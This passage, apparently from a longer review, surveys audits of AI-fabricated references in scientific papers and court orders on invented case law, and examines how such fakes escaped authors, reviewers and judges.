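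By this method, papers with fabricated references had last authors, usually the senior ones, who had published far less before 2023 than comparable authors. The gap was 62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 this gap had largely closed, because these last authors were publishing much more than before. People writing alone or in small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references.

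Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers know the literature less well and so find it harder to notice a work that doesn't exist. If so, expertise protects authors to some extent. But newcomers may also use AI tools more, and larger teams have more people who might check the reference list, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authors' knowledge.

### Past moderators, editors and reviewers

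arXiv has no peer review, but its moderators turn away some submissions with the help of screening software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated references that authors submitted ended up on arXiv. Checking reference lists isn't the moderators' job, so they were probably rejecting papers for other faults that tend to go with careless referencing.

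To see how often journal review removes fabricated references, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there. Reviewers can't be credited with removing all of the other 14.7%, because authors also cut and replace references when they shorten a paper or respond to unrelated comments. The comparison also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, including any that an editor rejected because of their references, so it may miss some of the fabricated references that journals caught.

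The share of references that were fabricated was lowest in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

These figures don't show whether reviewers read a fake reference and believed it or never read it. Telling the two apart would require comparing how often crude and convincing fakes survive the same review. If the convincing ones survived more often, that would suggest that reviewers look at references and that appearance matters.

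### Whose names the fakes carry

Fabricated references might look right to experts because they include names the experts know. Zhao and colleagues tested part of this idea by matching author names in arXiv papers' references to profiles of real researchers. Because many names are common, they accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work.

Among names that could be matched to a researcher profile, fabricated references credited more prominent people than real references from the same month and field did. These researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. However, names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match any profile.

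The author lists were also shorter than those of real references, although teams in most sciences have been growing. In many fields, the first author is a junior researcher who did most of the work and the last author is the senior one. This pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the fakes. That fits the invented coauthors Topaz and colleagues found when they tested models, since made-up names would not follow the usual order of seniority.

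So a specialist reading these references would see more famous names than usual, and also more names of people who don't exist. The famous names might well reassure the specialist. An unknown name wouldn't, but it isn't a warning sign either, since every field has students publishing their first paper. A short author list or a junior last author is just as ordinary in any single reference. The oddities are noticeable only when someone compares thousands of references, which no reviewer does.

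In papers with fabricated references, the genuine references also tended to name more productive and more cited researchers than those in comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of these genuine references came from a model too. If so, a prominent name is poor evidence that a model's reference is real.

Zhao and colleagues accepted only researchers who work close to the citing paper's subject, so their profile couldn't measure how often a model attaches a famous name from the wrong field, which a specialist would notice at once. The papers' authors may also have deleted references that looked odd, which would then be missing from the sample. The profile covers only names, so it doesn't measure how plausible the titles were. It is good evidence that well-known researchers get more than their share of false credit, but it can't show that their names persuaded anyone.

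### A stricter count in medicine

Topaz's audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covers 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, his team judged each reference separately. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and used AI to exclude titles that authors had merely abbreviated. *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, a statement from Topaz's school, Columbia Nursing, reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

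Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a work that doesn't exist in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise since 2023. The "twelvefold" in some headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 56.9.

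As in the other archives, most affected papers had only one or two fakes, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The Decoder reports that all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow subject. Review articles, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. When Topaz's team did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

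Zhao and colleagues arrived at a rate more than 25 times as high as Topaz's team did for the same archive, PubMed Central. They put the share of fabricated references at 0.27% in August 2025. The papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so that is roughly 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. Topaz's team counted 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or about half a reference per 100 papers.

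Part of the reason is that the teams checked different references. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) counts 125.6 million references in the papers, so this exclusion may explain why the team checked only 97.1 million. Publishers and archives usually add these identifiers by matching a reference to a record, and an invented reference has no record to match, so the team probably skipped many of the inventions. Topaz and colleagues later described the fakes they had caught as having invented titles and authors, with mismatched identifiers that lead to unrelated papers.

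Topaz's team estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed, so their count of 4,046 is close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because it includes the effects of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, as well as real works whose titles a model or an author garbled badly. The true number in PubMed Central is probably between the two figures.

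### Conferences in computer science

Audits of computer science conferences are smaller, so researchers can check the flagged references by hand. Xu and colleagues, whose test of 13 models is described earlier, also examined all 56,381 papers that eight AI and computer security conferences published from 2020 to 2025. A program checked the papers' roughly 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 whose titles were less than 90% similar to any record it found. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged references. Just over half (51.4%) were genuine, and another 19.4% were websites, software or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, and 604 papers (1.07%) contained at least one of them.

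Some of the invalid references in those 604 papers did not come from chatbots. Of the 739 invalid references, 136 were real works with seriously wrong details, usually in the title. The others were untraceable, but some of those predate ChatGPT. For instance, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the conference proceedings contain no such paper. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% a year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. That is about 105 more papers than expected from the earlier average.

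Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that the program had accepted, to see whether it had let fakes through. They found nothing wrong, but the sample is too small to rule out thousands of invalid references. If one accepted reference in 200 were invalid, or some 11,000 in total, a sample of 400 would still contain none about 13% of the time.

In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem checked the references in papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and USENIX Security, a major computer security conference. They built a tool, RefChecker, that looks up each reference in several catalogues and then searches the web for those it can't find. About one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Some papers had five or more, and the tool also flagged references in award-winning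 papers.

One in twenty would be about 22 of the 438 papers at USENIX Security in 2025, but Xu and colleagues found only 11 papers with an invalid reference at that conference in all six years. The counts probably differ mainly because Russinovich and colleagues also count a real title with a substantially wrong author list, which a title search accepts. They call their definition conservative because it ignores wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names, but it includes wrong author lists, which language models often produce. They also describe the references as "likely" fabricated, and some may be false alarms.

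Such author lists do seem to be new. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They flagged every reference without an exact match in online records, then checked the flagged ones by hand, including the pages where the cited paper should have been. In the 2021 proceedings they found no nonexistent titles and no reference in which most of the listed authors were wrong. In the 2025 proceedings they found 38 references with nonexistent titles, some of them rewordings of real ones, in 13 of 353 papers. They also found that 46 references, including the wholly invented ones, had mostly wrong authors. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but nobody disclosed using it for references.

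The number of papers with confirmed fabricated references at the main language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from those two years. They checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications, so they would have missed most invented journal articles. They found 2,950 papers with at least one suspect reference and checked these references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fake in each paper. They confirmed a fake in 295 papers, or one in ten. The share was 5% among papers with one suspect reference and 61% among those with four.

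Sakai and colleagues also have some indirect evidence that peer review removes some affected papers. Between 24% and 30% of submissions that authors had made public in 2025 had at least one suspect reference, depending on the review round, compared with 18% of papers accepted that year. This evidence is weak because most suspect references were false alarms and authors had made only about a fifth of submissions public. Reviewers may also have rejected the affected papers for other weaknesses.

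*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, where 14 papers from 2025 and 2026 contained 30 fabricated references. Most of those papers appeared at one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026, where they made up 2.3% of the proceedings. Here too, most suspicious-looking references were misprints or acceptable variants.

| Audit | What counts as fabricated | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
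| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in titles without a match since 2022 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz's *Lancet* audit | Title missing from four databases, in references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | Title untraceable or seriously wrong, after a check by hand | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such paper, or at least two details wrong, in references to arXiv or the three conferences | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |
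| Bienz and colleagues | Title not found at the cited place or elsewhere, or reworded | 3.7% of papers, 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% of papers with two or more, NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 |

The first row looks small only because it is a share of references. At about 50 references per paper, fakes making up 0.3% of references would appear in as many as 15% of papers if each affected paper had only one. The other rows differ partly because they cover different subjects, but definitions matter at least as much, as the two sets of results for USENIX Security show. Still, every team that compared years found a sharp rise by 2025. A change in one catalogue is unlikely to explain this, because the teams used different catalogues, subjects and rules.

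### Fakes that enter the catalogues

Audits look for fabricated references by checking them against a catalogue, but fabricated works have begun to appear in the catalogues themselves. Google Scholar lists some works that are found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fake reference in an online paper can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that entries for nonexistent works have become much more common since 2024.

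Sakai and colleagues give the example of "Distraction-based attack prompts", which Google Scholar listed as an ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper appeared at ACL 2024, yet at least two papers cite it. An author who found the listing would have had no reason to doubt it, and may never have used a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author used AI, and they oppose automatic penalties.

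Ordinary errors spread the same way. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite AugMix, a real method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. They traced the error to OpenReview, the site where many AI conferences run their reviews, whose button for copying the reference gave the wrong title.

Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so their count misses fakes that have been copied widely enough. Finding a full text doesn't always prove that a paper is real either. Bienz and colleagues found one cited title only on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. Someone had uploaded it on the day the citing paper was due, with empty figures and lists instead of paragraphs, and the same account has since posted about 40 similar papers. Sakai and colleagues advise authors to take references directly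 from the original publisher or archive.

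## What fabricated references look like, and who noticed them

The audits count fabricated references but print only a few of them. GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS 2025 papers is more useful for close study because Shmatko and colleagues printed 100 references in full and explained what was wrong with each. The article recommends GPTZero's own product to authors, reviewers and editors, so the company gains if the problem looks large. But anyone can look up the references, and university researchers without such a product, including Sakai and colleagues, have found the same problem elsewhere.

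The tool flagged every reference it could not find online. It also flags real archival documents and unpublished work this way, so GPTZero's staff checked the flagged references by hand. The company claims to have found hundreds of fabrications, and it published 100 without explaining how it chose them. It counts 51 affected papers in one place and 53 in another. The published entries list 51 different papers. Four of these account for 28 of the references, and the other 47 have one or two each.

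GPTZero counts a reference as hallucinated if it has errors that language models often make and people rarely do, such as a paraphrased title or an added coauthor. Some of the 100 therefore refer to works that exist. One gives the right title and first author of a real paper, but the other authors are all false.

### An example of each kind

Ansari sorted the references by the flaw he thought a reviewer would notice most easily. He classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as partly real. Another 4 had a mismatched identifier, 2 contained placeholder text, and the last had a plausible title and little else.

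Completely fabricated references range from crude to convincing. One credits John Smith and Jane Doe with "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", and gives a volume, page numbers, a DOI and a web address in a real engineering journal. The journal never published the article, and the DOI and web address are false. Another invents a four-author paper, "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", supposedly from a 2023 signal processing conference. The title is plausible because a transformer that handles space and time together is a sensible way to process the output of an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. A specialist would have to search the conference proceedings to find anything wrong.

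Ansari's main example of a partly real reference credits Mario Paolone and eight other researchers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", dated 2020. The nine did write a paper together that year, but it had a different title and appeared elsewhere. An electrical engineer might well remember the collaboration and assume the rest is correct.

The reference to EFL, discussed in the first section, is Ansari's example of a mismatched identifier. GPTZero's list also has one from economics that credits Claudia Goldin with "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" in a 2014 issue of the *American Economic Review*. Goldin never wrote a paper with that title, and the page numbers belong to an unrelated article. The title is plausible because she won a Nobel prize for her research on women's work and pay.

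Both references that Ansari classed as placeholders begin "Firstname Lastname and Others". One ends with a note that the web address or arXiv number is "to be updated". GPTZero suggests that this reference may stand for a real paper from the following year.

The remaining reference is "Nanda, N. (2023). Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, and induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Neel Nanda is a well-known researcher in the field and wrote several similar pieces that year. The reference has no journal or link, so a reader can only search for the title.

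The table sets out what three kinds of hurried reader would probably conclude from these references.

| Reference | Glances at it | Recognises a name | Follows the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Doe on avatars | Accepts the title, but may wonder about the names | Has no real researcher to recognise | Finds that it doesn't work |
| Paolone and eight others on power systems | Accepts it | Accepts it, perhaps recalling the real paper | Has no link to follow |
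| EFL, with another paper's arXiv number | Accepts it | Accepts it | Finds a real paper on a related subject and may accept it |
| "Firstname Lastname" on driving | Sees at once that it is unfinished | Has no name to recognise | Has no link to follow |
| Nanda on induction heads | Accepts it | Accepts it, as the subject is right | Has no link to follow |

Recognizing the names is the worst guide of the three, because it makes readers more confident in fabricated references that credit real researchers with work in their own field. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature* by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines a reference that a model produced in a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 review of single-session interventions for mental health. Schleider does publish on such interventions for teenagers, and the other two have published with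 her. The volume fits the year, the page numbers fit the volume, and the DOI starts like others from the same journal. The DOI leads nowhere, so a single click would expose the fake, but a psychologist who knew all these people would have less reason to click than someone outside the field.

Outright inventions and garbled real references are harder to tell apart than Ansari's totals suggest. He classed "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" as an invention with a working arXiv number attached. According to Shmatko and colleagues, the citing paper's authors later explained that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper on a different subject with the same first author, Mehdi Azabou. Only they could have known this. An unknown number of the other 65 references he classed as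 inventions may have a similar history, which weakens his conclusion that models mostly invent references and seldom corrupt real ones.

### Did plausibility get them past review?

Ansari also gave each reference a secondary category and found that all 100 combined at least two kinds of deception. He argues that this layering explains why peer review failed. A busy reviewer might check whether the title suits the field, the link works and the names are familiar. A reference that passes these quick tests would get through, even though a full comparison with the record would expose it.

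The 100% figure is largely a result of how Ansari defined his categories. The most common secondary category was a plausible title, which he assigned to 63 references, including 50 of the 66 outright inventions. Every invented reference needs a title, and a model writing about a field will nearly always produce one that suits it, so labeling the reference both an invention and a plausible title describes one fabrication twice. The definitions also conflict. An outright invention is supposed to have no real elements, including its identifier, but Ansari put the Mineclip reference in that group even though its arXiv number works.

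Ansari put 33 references in the mismatched identifier category, 4 as the main flaw and 29 as the secondary one. GPTZero's comments mention an arXiv number or journal location that leads to a different work for only about 20 of the 100 references. The comments may be incomplete, but a second person sorting the references could easily have reached different totals. Ansari did all the sorting himself over three days, and nobody repeated it.

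A bigger weakness is that he observed no reviewers. His three quick tests are guesses about what reviewers do, and the crudest entries are evidence against those guesses. Eight of the 100 contain text that no careful reader would accept: the two by "Firstname Lastname", the one by John Smith and Jane Doe, one by "John Doe and Jane Smith", one by "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and the three "XXXX" entries in Park and Cho's paper. These eight appeared in five papers with at least three reviewers each, so 15 or more people had a chance to object. The papers' authors missed them too, though they had even more reason to read their own reference lists.

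Ansari accepts part of this, concluding from the "Firstname Lastname" entries that checking references isn't part of a reviewer's normal work. But if he is right, the layers aren't needed to explain how the other 92 got through.

Having several false parts could even make a fake easier to catch. In most of the fakes that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed in computing education research, more than one clue pointed to fabrication. A reference with a false title, false authors and a mismatched number gives a checker three chances to notice a problem, compared with one chance if only a coauthor is false. The extra false parts help a fake only when the reader stops after one quick test.

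The crude entries are not conclusive either. Authors hand in a final version after NeurIPS accepts a paper, and some of the fakes may have been added then, when no reviewer would see them. That can't explain every case, because GPTZero's earlier scan of ICLR 2026 submissions found more than 50 fabricated references in papers still under review, and some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. Reviewers may also have caught most crude fakes. The list would look the same if authors had submitted 80 of them and reviewers had missed only these eight. Convincing fakes may therefore have had a better chance of passing, even though some crude ones passed too.

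### Fabrications copied from earlier papers

An author can also copy a fabricated reference from an existing document. Ansari describes another route, contamination inheritance, in which a model learns a fake reference from a paper in its training text and later reproduces it. His one example comes from *NFL-BA* (Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper that improved a method for mapping a scene with a moving camera that carries its own light. GPTZero found that *NFL-BA* cited a 2022 conference paper called "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", which doesn't exist. Ansari found the same reference in the first version of what he took to be another paper, posted on arXiv in December 2024, and suggested that a model had learned it there.

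The other paper is an early draft of the same one. *NFL-BA* (2024) has the same first author and proposes the same method, tested on the same colonoscopy videos. The researchers probably kept their own reference list as they revised the paper. Another entry supports this explanation. The 2024 draft cites "C. Lichy and Other authors" for a paper on pages "zz–aa", immediately before a genuine paper on a similar subject by Daniel Lichy and two colleagues. The same unfinished entry is still in the September 2025 version of *NFL-BA*, so the researchers had overlooked it for nine months.

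This leaves no confirmed case of a model learning a fake reference and repeating it. Topaz and colleagues found that models seldom reproduced fakes already in print, which is some evidence against the idea. But those fakes may have been too rare in the training text for models to learn them, and a fake that dozens of papers had copied would be more likely to be repeated. It is easier to show that people copy fake references, as with the nonexistent paper that Google Scholar lists and at least two papers cite.

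### Authors who did not recognise their own work

Researchers can tell that a reference is fabricated, however plausible it looks, when it credits them with work they never wrote. According to Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations*, a professor emailed Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore, who often work together on online education, to ask for a 2023 paper credited to them, "Instructional presence and learner success in synchronous and asynchronous eLearning", so he could share it with his students. They had written no such paper. The reference was in the correct style and named a real journal in which Moore had published, but its DOI led to a "DOI not found" page, according to the report as quoted by the news aggregator Briefly in *Journal Submissions Riddled With AI-Created Fake Citations*.

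Hodges also caught a fake while reviewing a book proposal. The proposal's list of competing books included a volume that he and Moore had supposedly edited for Springer, with a short summary of its contents. He recognized the fake because he knew which books he had edited, but another expert on online education would have had to look the book up.

Early in 2026, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He develops ways to detect fabricated papers, so a citation from dentistry surprised him, and he told Naddaf and Quill that he couldn't recognise his own reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the fake reference on PubPeer, a site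 where researchers comment on published papers, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint.

The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told Naddaf and Quill that he and his co-authors had also used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all. He described the reference to Cabanac's work as a corrupted citation that a language model suggested and that was added by accident during drafting, so at least one reference evidently escaped verification. Duane said that it did not affect the paper's conclusions.

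Catching a fake this way takes luck, because the fake has to name a real person and that person has to hear about it. Many fakes credit people who don't exist, so there is no one to disown them.

### Readers, librarians and editors who looked

Readers discovered other fakes when they tried to look up the sources. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, was looking into a whistleblowing case when she found an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* about whistleblowers with disabilities in Ethiopian public education. Some of its references interested her, so she tried to read them. "To my surprise, those articles didn't exist," she told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on problems in published research. She found the fakes because she wanted to read the articles, whereas a peer reviewer usually wants only to judge the paper that cites them.

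Librarians are often asked to find articles and journal issues that turn out not to exist. These requests can take a long time to settle, because an item missing from one catalogue may be in another. In a case reported by Retraction Watch (2026), a librarian found many fake references in a medical journal article on the psychological burden of an ileostomy, an operation that brings part of the small intestine out through an opening in the abdomen. The only author, a psychologist who trains postdoctoral fellows, acknowledged that the references were false and said she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. That may be true, but the journal published that draft, so nobody there had checked the references either.

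Some journal editors have started checking submissions for fake references. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks these by hand, which she did not do before 2025. Editors' expertise alone is not enough to catch fake references. The editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom in which at least nine of the 31 references cited a nonexistent article or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Some of these credited real scholars with articles they had not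 written.

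## Invented case law in court decisions

Courts document these failures more fully than journals do. A judge who finds that a lawyer has cited a nonexistent case often publishes an order that quotes the citation, names the people who handled the brief and explains how the fabrication was discovered. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions from around the world in an online database.

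### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. It leaves out bare allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes as a judgment call. Most entries concern fabricated citations, but some concern false quotations, misrepresented cases or invented exhibits. An entry doesn't always mean that the court punished someone. Of 50 entries for decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 list a warning.

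The list grew from 912 entries around the end of January 2026 to 1,455 on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involved expert witnesses, judges or prosecutors. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the UK, which had reached 100 cases by 28 October, some of them only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

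The legal forms company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. So nearly half of the errors involved a case that a reader could find.

Most lawyers on the list work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) read the orders in 114 US cases up to October 2025, which involved 129 firms or government offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the suspect material in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. These shares of the known cases don't show that small firms are more careless, because small practices make up much of the American legal profession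 and may also have poorer access to legal databases and fewer staff to check a brief.

### Only what courts noticed

An invented case enters the database only if someone looks it up, the judge learns that it is fake, and the judge then writes about it. If a lawyer quietly withdraws the brief, the parties settle or the judge ignores the citation without comment, no decision records the invention. Charlotin says he doesn't track all fake citations. Vaquill notes that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

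Even a suspicious court may not check everything. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained fabrications. Charlotin then ran his own checking program, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

The count has therefore grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, and because readers now send Charlotin decisions that he might have missed, though more people may also be filing such cases. The count may also overrepresent nonexistent authorities. In 47 of the 50 January entries, at least one cited authority didn't exist. The other three consisted entirely of false quotations, misdescribed cases or outdated law, which courts may miss most often because they take longer to detect.

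Individual court orders are more informative than the totals because some record who noticed the invented case law, what that person did, and who had already read the brief without noticing.

### Opponents who could not find the cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this deadline. One of them, Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, mostly in state courts, asked ChatGPT for some. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's account of what followed, has become the standard reference on the subject, although Western Australia's Court of Appeal had identified fictitious authorities in an appeal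 six weeks earlier.

Two weeks after Mata filed his brief, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited, seven of which they listed, and that the few they had found didn't support his argument. Judge Kevin Castel searched for them himself, couldn't find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. One was from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Castel asked that court's clerk about the case, and the clerk confirmed that the court had had no party named Varghese since at least 2010 (Castel, 2023, *Order to Show Cause*).

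Much about *Varghese* looked right. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, had the correct form for the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals decisions. The defendant was a real airline. Two of the three judges named, Adalberto Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum, sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The opinion addressed the exact point in dispute, the treaty's time limit and the automatic pause on lawsuits that follows a bankruptcy filing, and quoted earlier decisions in support. Castel acknowledged that the fakes had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions".

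The opinion's text was much less convincing. It opened with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turned to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy switched from one chapter of the US bankruptcy code to another without explanation. The third judge, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to a different appeals court, and the opinion stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The cited page is in a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins 48 pages earlier.

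One authority quoted in the fake *Varghese* decision had a partly real citation that an aviation lawyer might well have recognised. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, in volume 516 of United States Reports. The version in *Varghese* kept the parties and the number 516 but changed the reporter to the Federal Reporter, the court to the Eleventh Circuit and the year to 2008. The real decision concerns damages for a death, not bankruptcy.

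*Varghese* therefore looked plausible when cited in a brief, but the full text did not read like a real judgment. Fake opinions may have become harder to spot since 2023, because newer models write longer and more consistent text. In this case, though, reading a page of the supposed opinion would have been enough to tell that it was fake.

Nobody on Mata's side checked the cases with any care. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court, had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. He told Castel that he had read the brief for flow and "large grammatical errors" and had looked at none of the cases. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, and failed to find it, but he relied on it anyway. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what they did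 after Avianca's reply, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem then.

Even people who know about fake cases can easily pass them on. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm against sanctions filed a brief that listed three of the invented cases in its table of authorities as though they were real. They noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

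Avianca's lawyers found the problem by searching for the cases. The order does not show whether they became suspicious because the holdings surprised them or were looking up every case in the brief, as opposing lawyers are supposed to.

### A judge who wanted to read more

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, gave the clearest account of an expert being fooled. In 2025 he was the special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case, in Jacquelyn Lacey's lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. State Farm said that notes in its claims files were privileged (protected as confidential legal communications), and Wilner asked each side for a short brief on the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) later filed his sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn statements.

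Lacey's brief cited a nonexistent case, *Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co.*, 198 Cal.App.3d 1357 (1989), with the quotation "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." The brief also attributed a long sentence to *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, a real 1985 decision, saying that claims file materials are not privileged unless counsel wrote or directed them. The sentence doesn't appear in the decision.

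*Booth* looked like a genuine citation in every way a reader could judge without searching for it. Allstate is a large insurer, so a policyholder suing it is an ordinary event. The cited reporter is the one that published California appeal court decisions in that period. The quotation is short and states the holding that Lacey's lawyers needed. Most importantly, the law was roughly correct, so an expert on privilege had no legal error to notice. Even after admitting that *Booth* didn't exist, the lawyers described the sentence attributed to it as a correct statement of law, and Wilner agreed that the inventions "weren't too far off the mark".

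Wilner wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up. He searched Westlaw, a legal database, for the *Booth* citation and then for the two party names among California and Ninth Circuit decisions, and found nothing either time. He called the experience scary because he had almost put the material in a judicial order.

Wilner's experience is rare direct evidence that an expert can examine an invented authority and find it convincing. Knowledge of the field can fail to raise suspicion when the invention agrees with what the expert already believes. Wilner caught the invention because the case interested him and he wanted to read it. He might not have looked it up otherwise.

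He had looked up only some of the brief's authorities, and he emailed the lawyers that afternoon about two of them. Within about two hours they sent a revised brief and told him they had included the two passages inadvertently. The new version left those passages out but still had about half a dozen other AI errors. Dissatisfied with the explanation, he ordered them to check every citation and say whether they had used AI. Their sworn statements identified a second nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, and more false quotations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. Fixing only the errors a reader finds can therefore leave most of them in place.

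The brief had passed through several lawyers at two firms. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI. They included the outline's citations in their draft. Ryan Keech, a partner there, commented on the draft's request and factual examples but did not check the citations. He assumed that someone would do so before filing, but nobody did. State Farm's lawyers could not catch the errors beforehand because both sides filed at the same time.

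Wilner refused to consider Lacey's briefs, denied the access to documents she had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon took a harsher view of a partial correction. It found in December 2025 that lawyers had deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup, and the $110,204 recorded for the case is the largest sum in the database for any US case involving a lawyer.

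### Opponents who missed them

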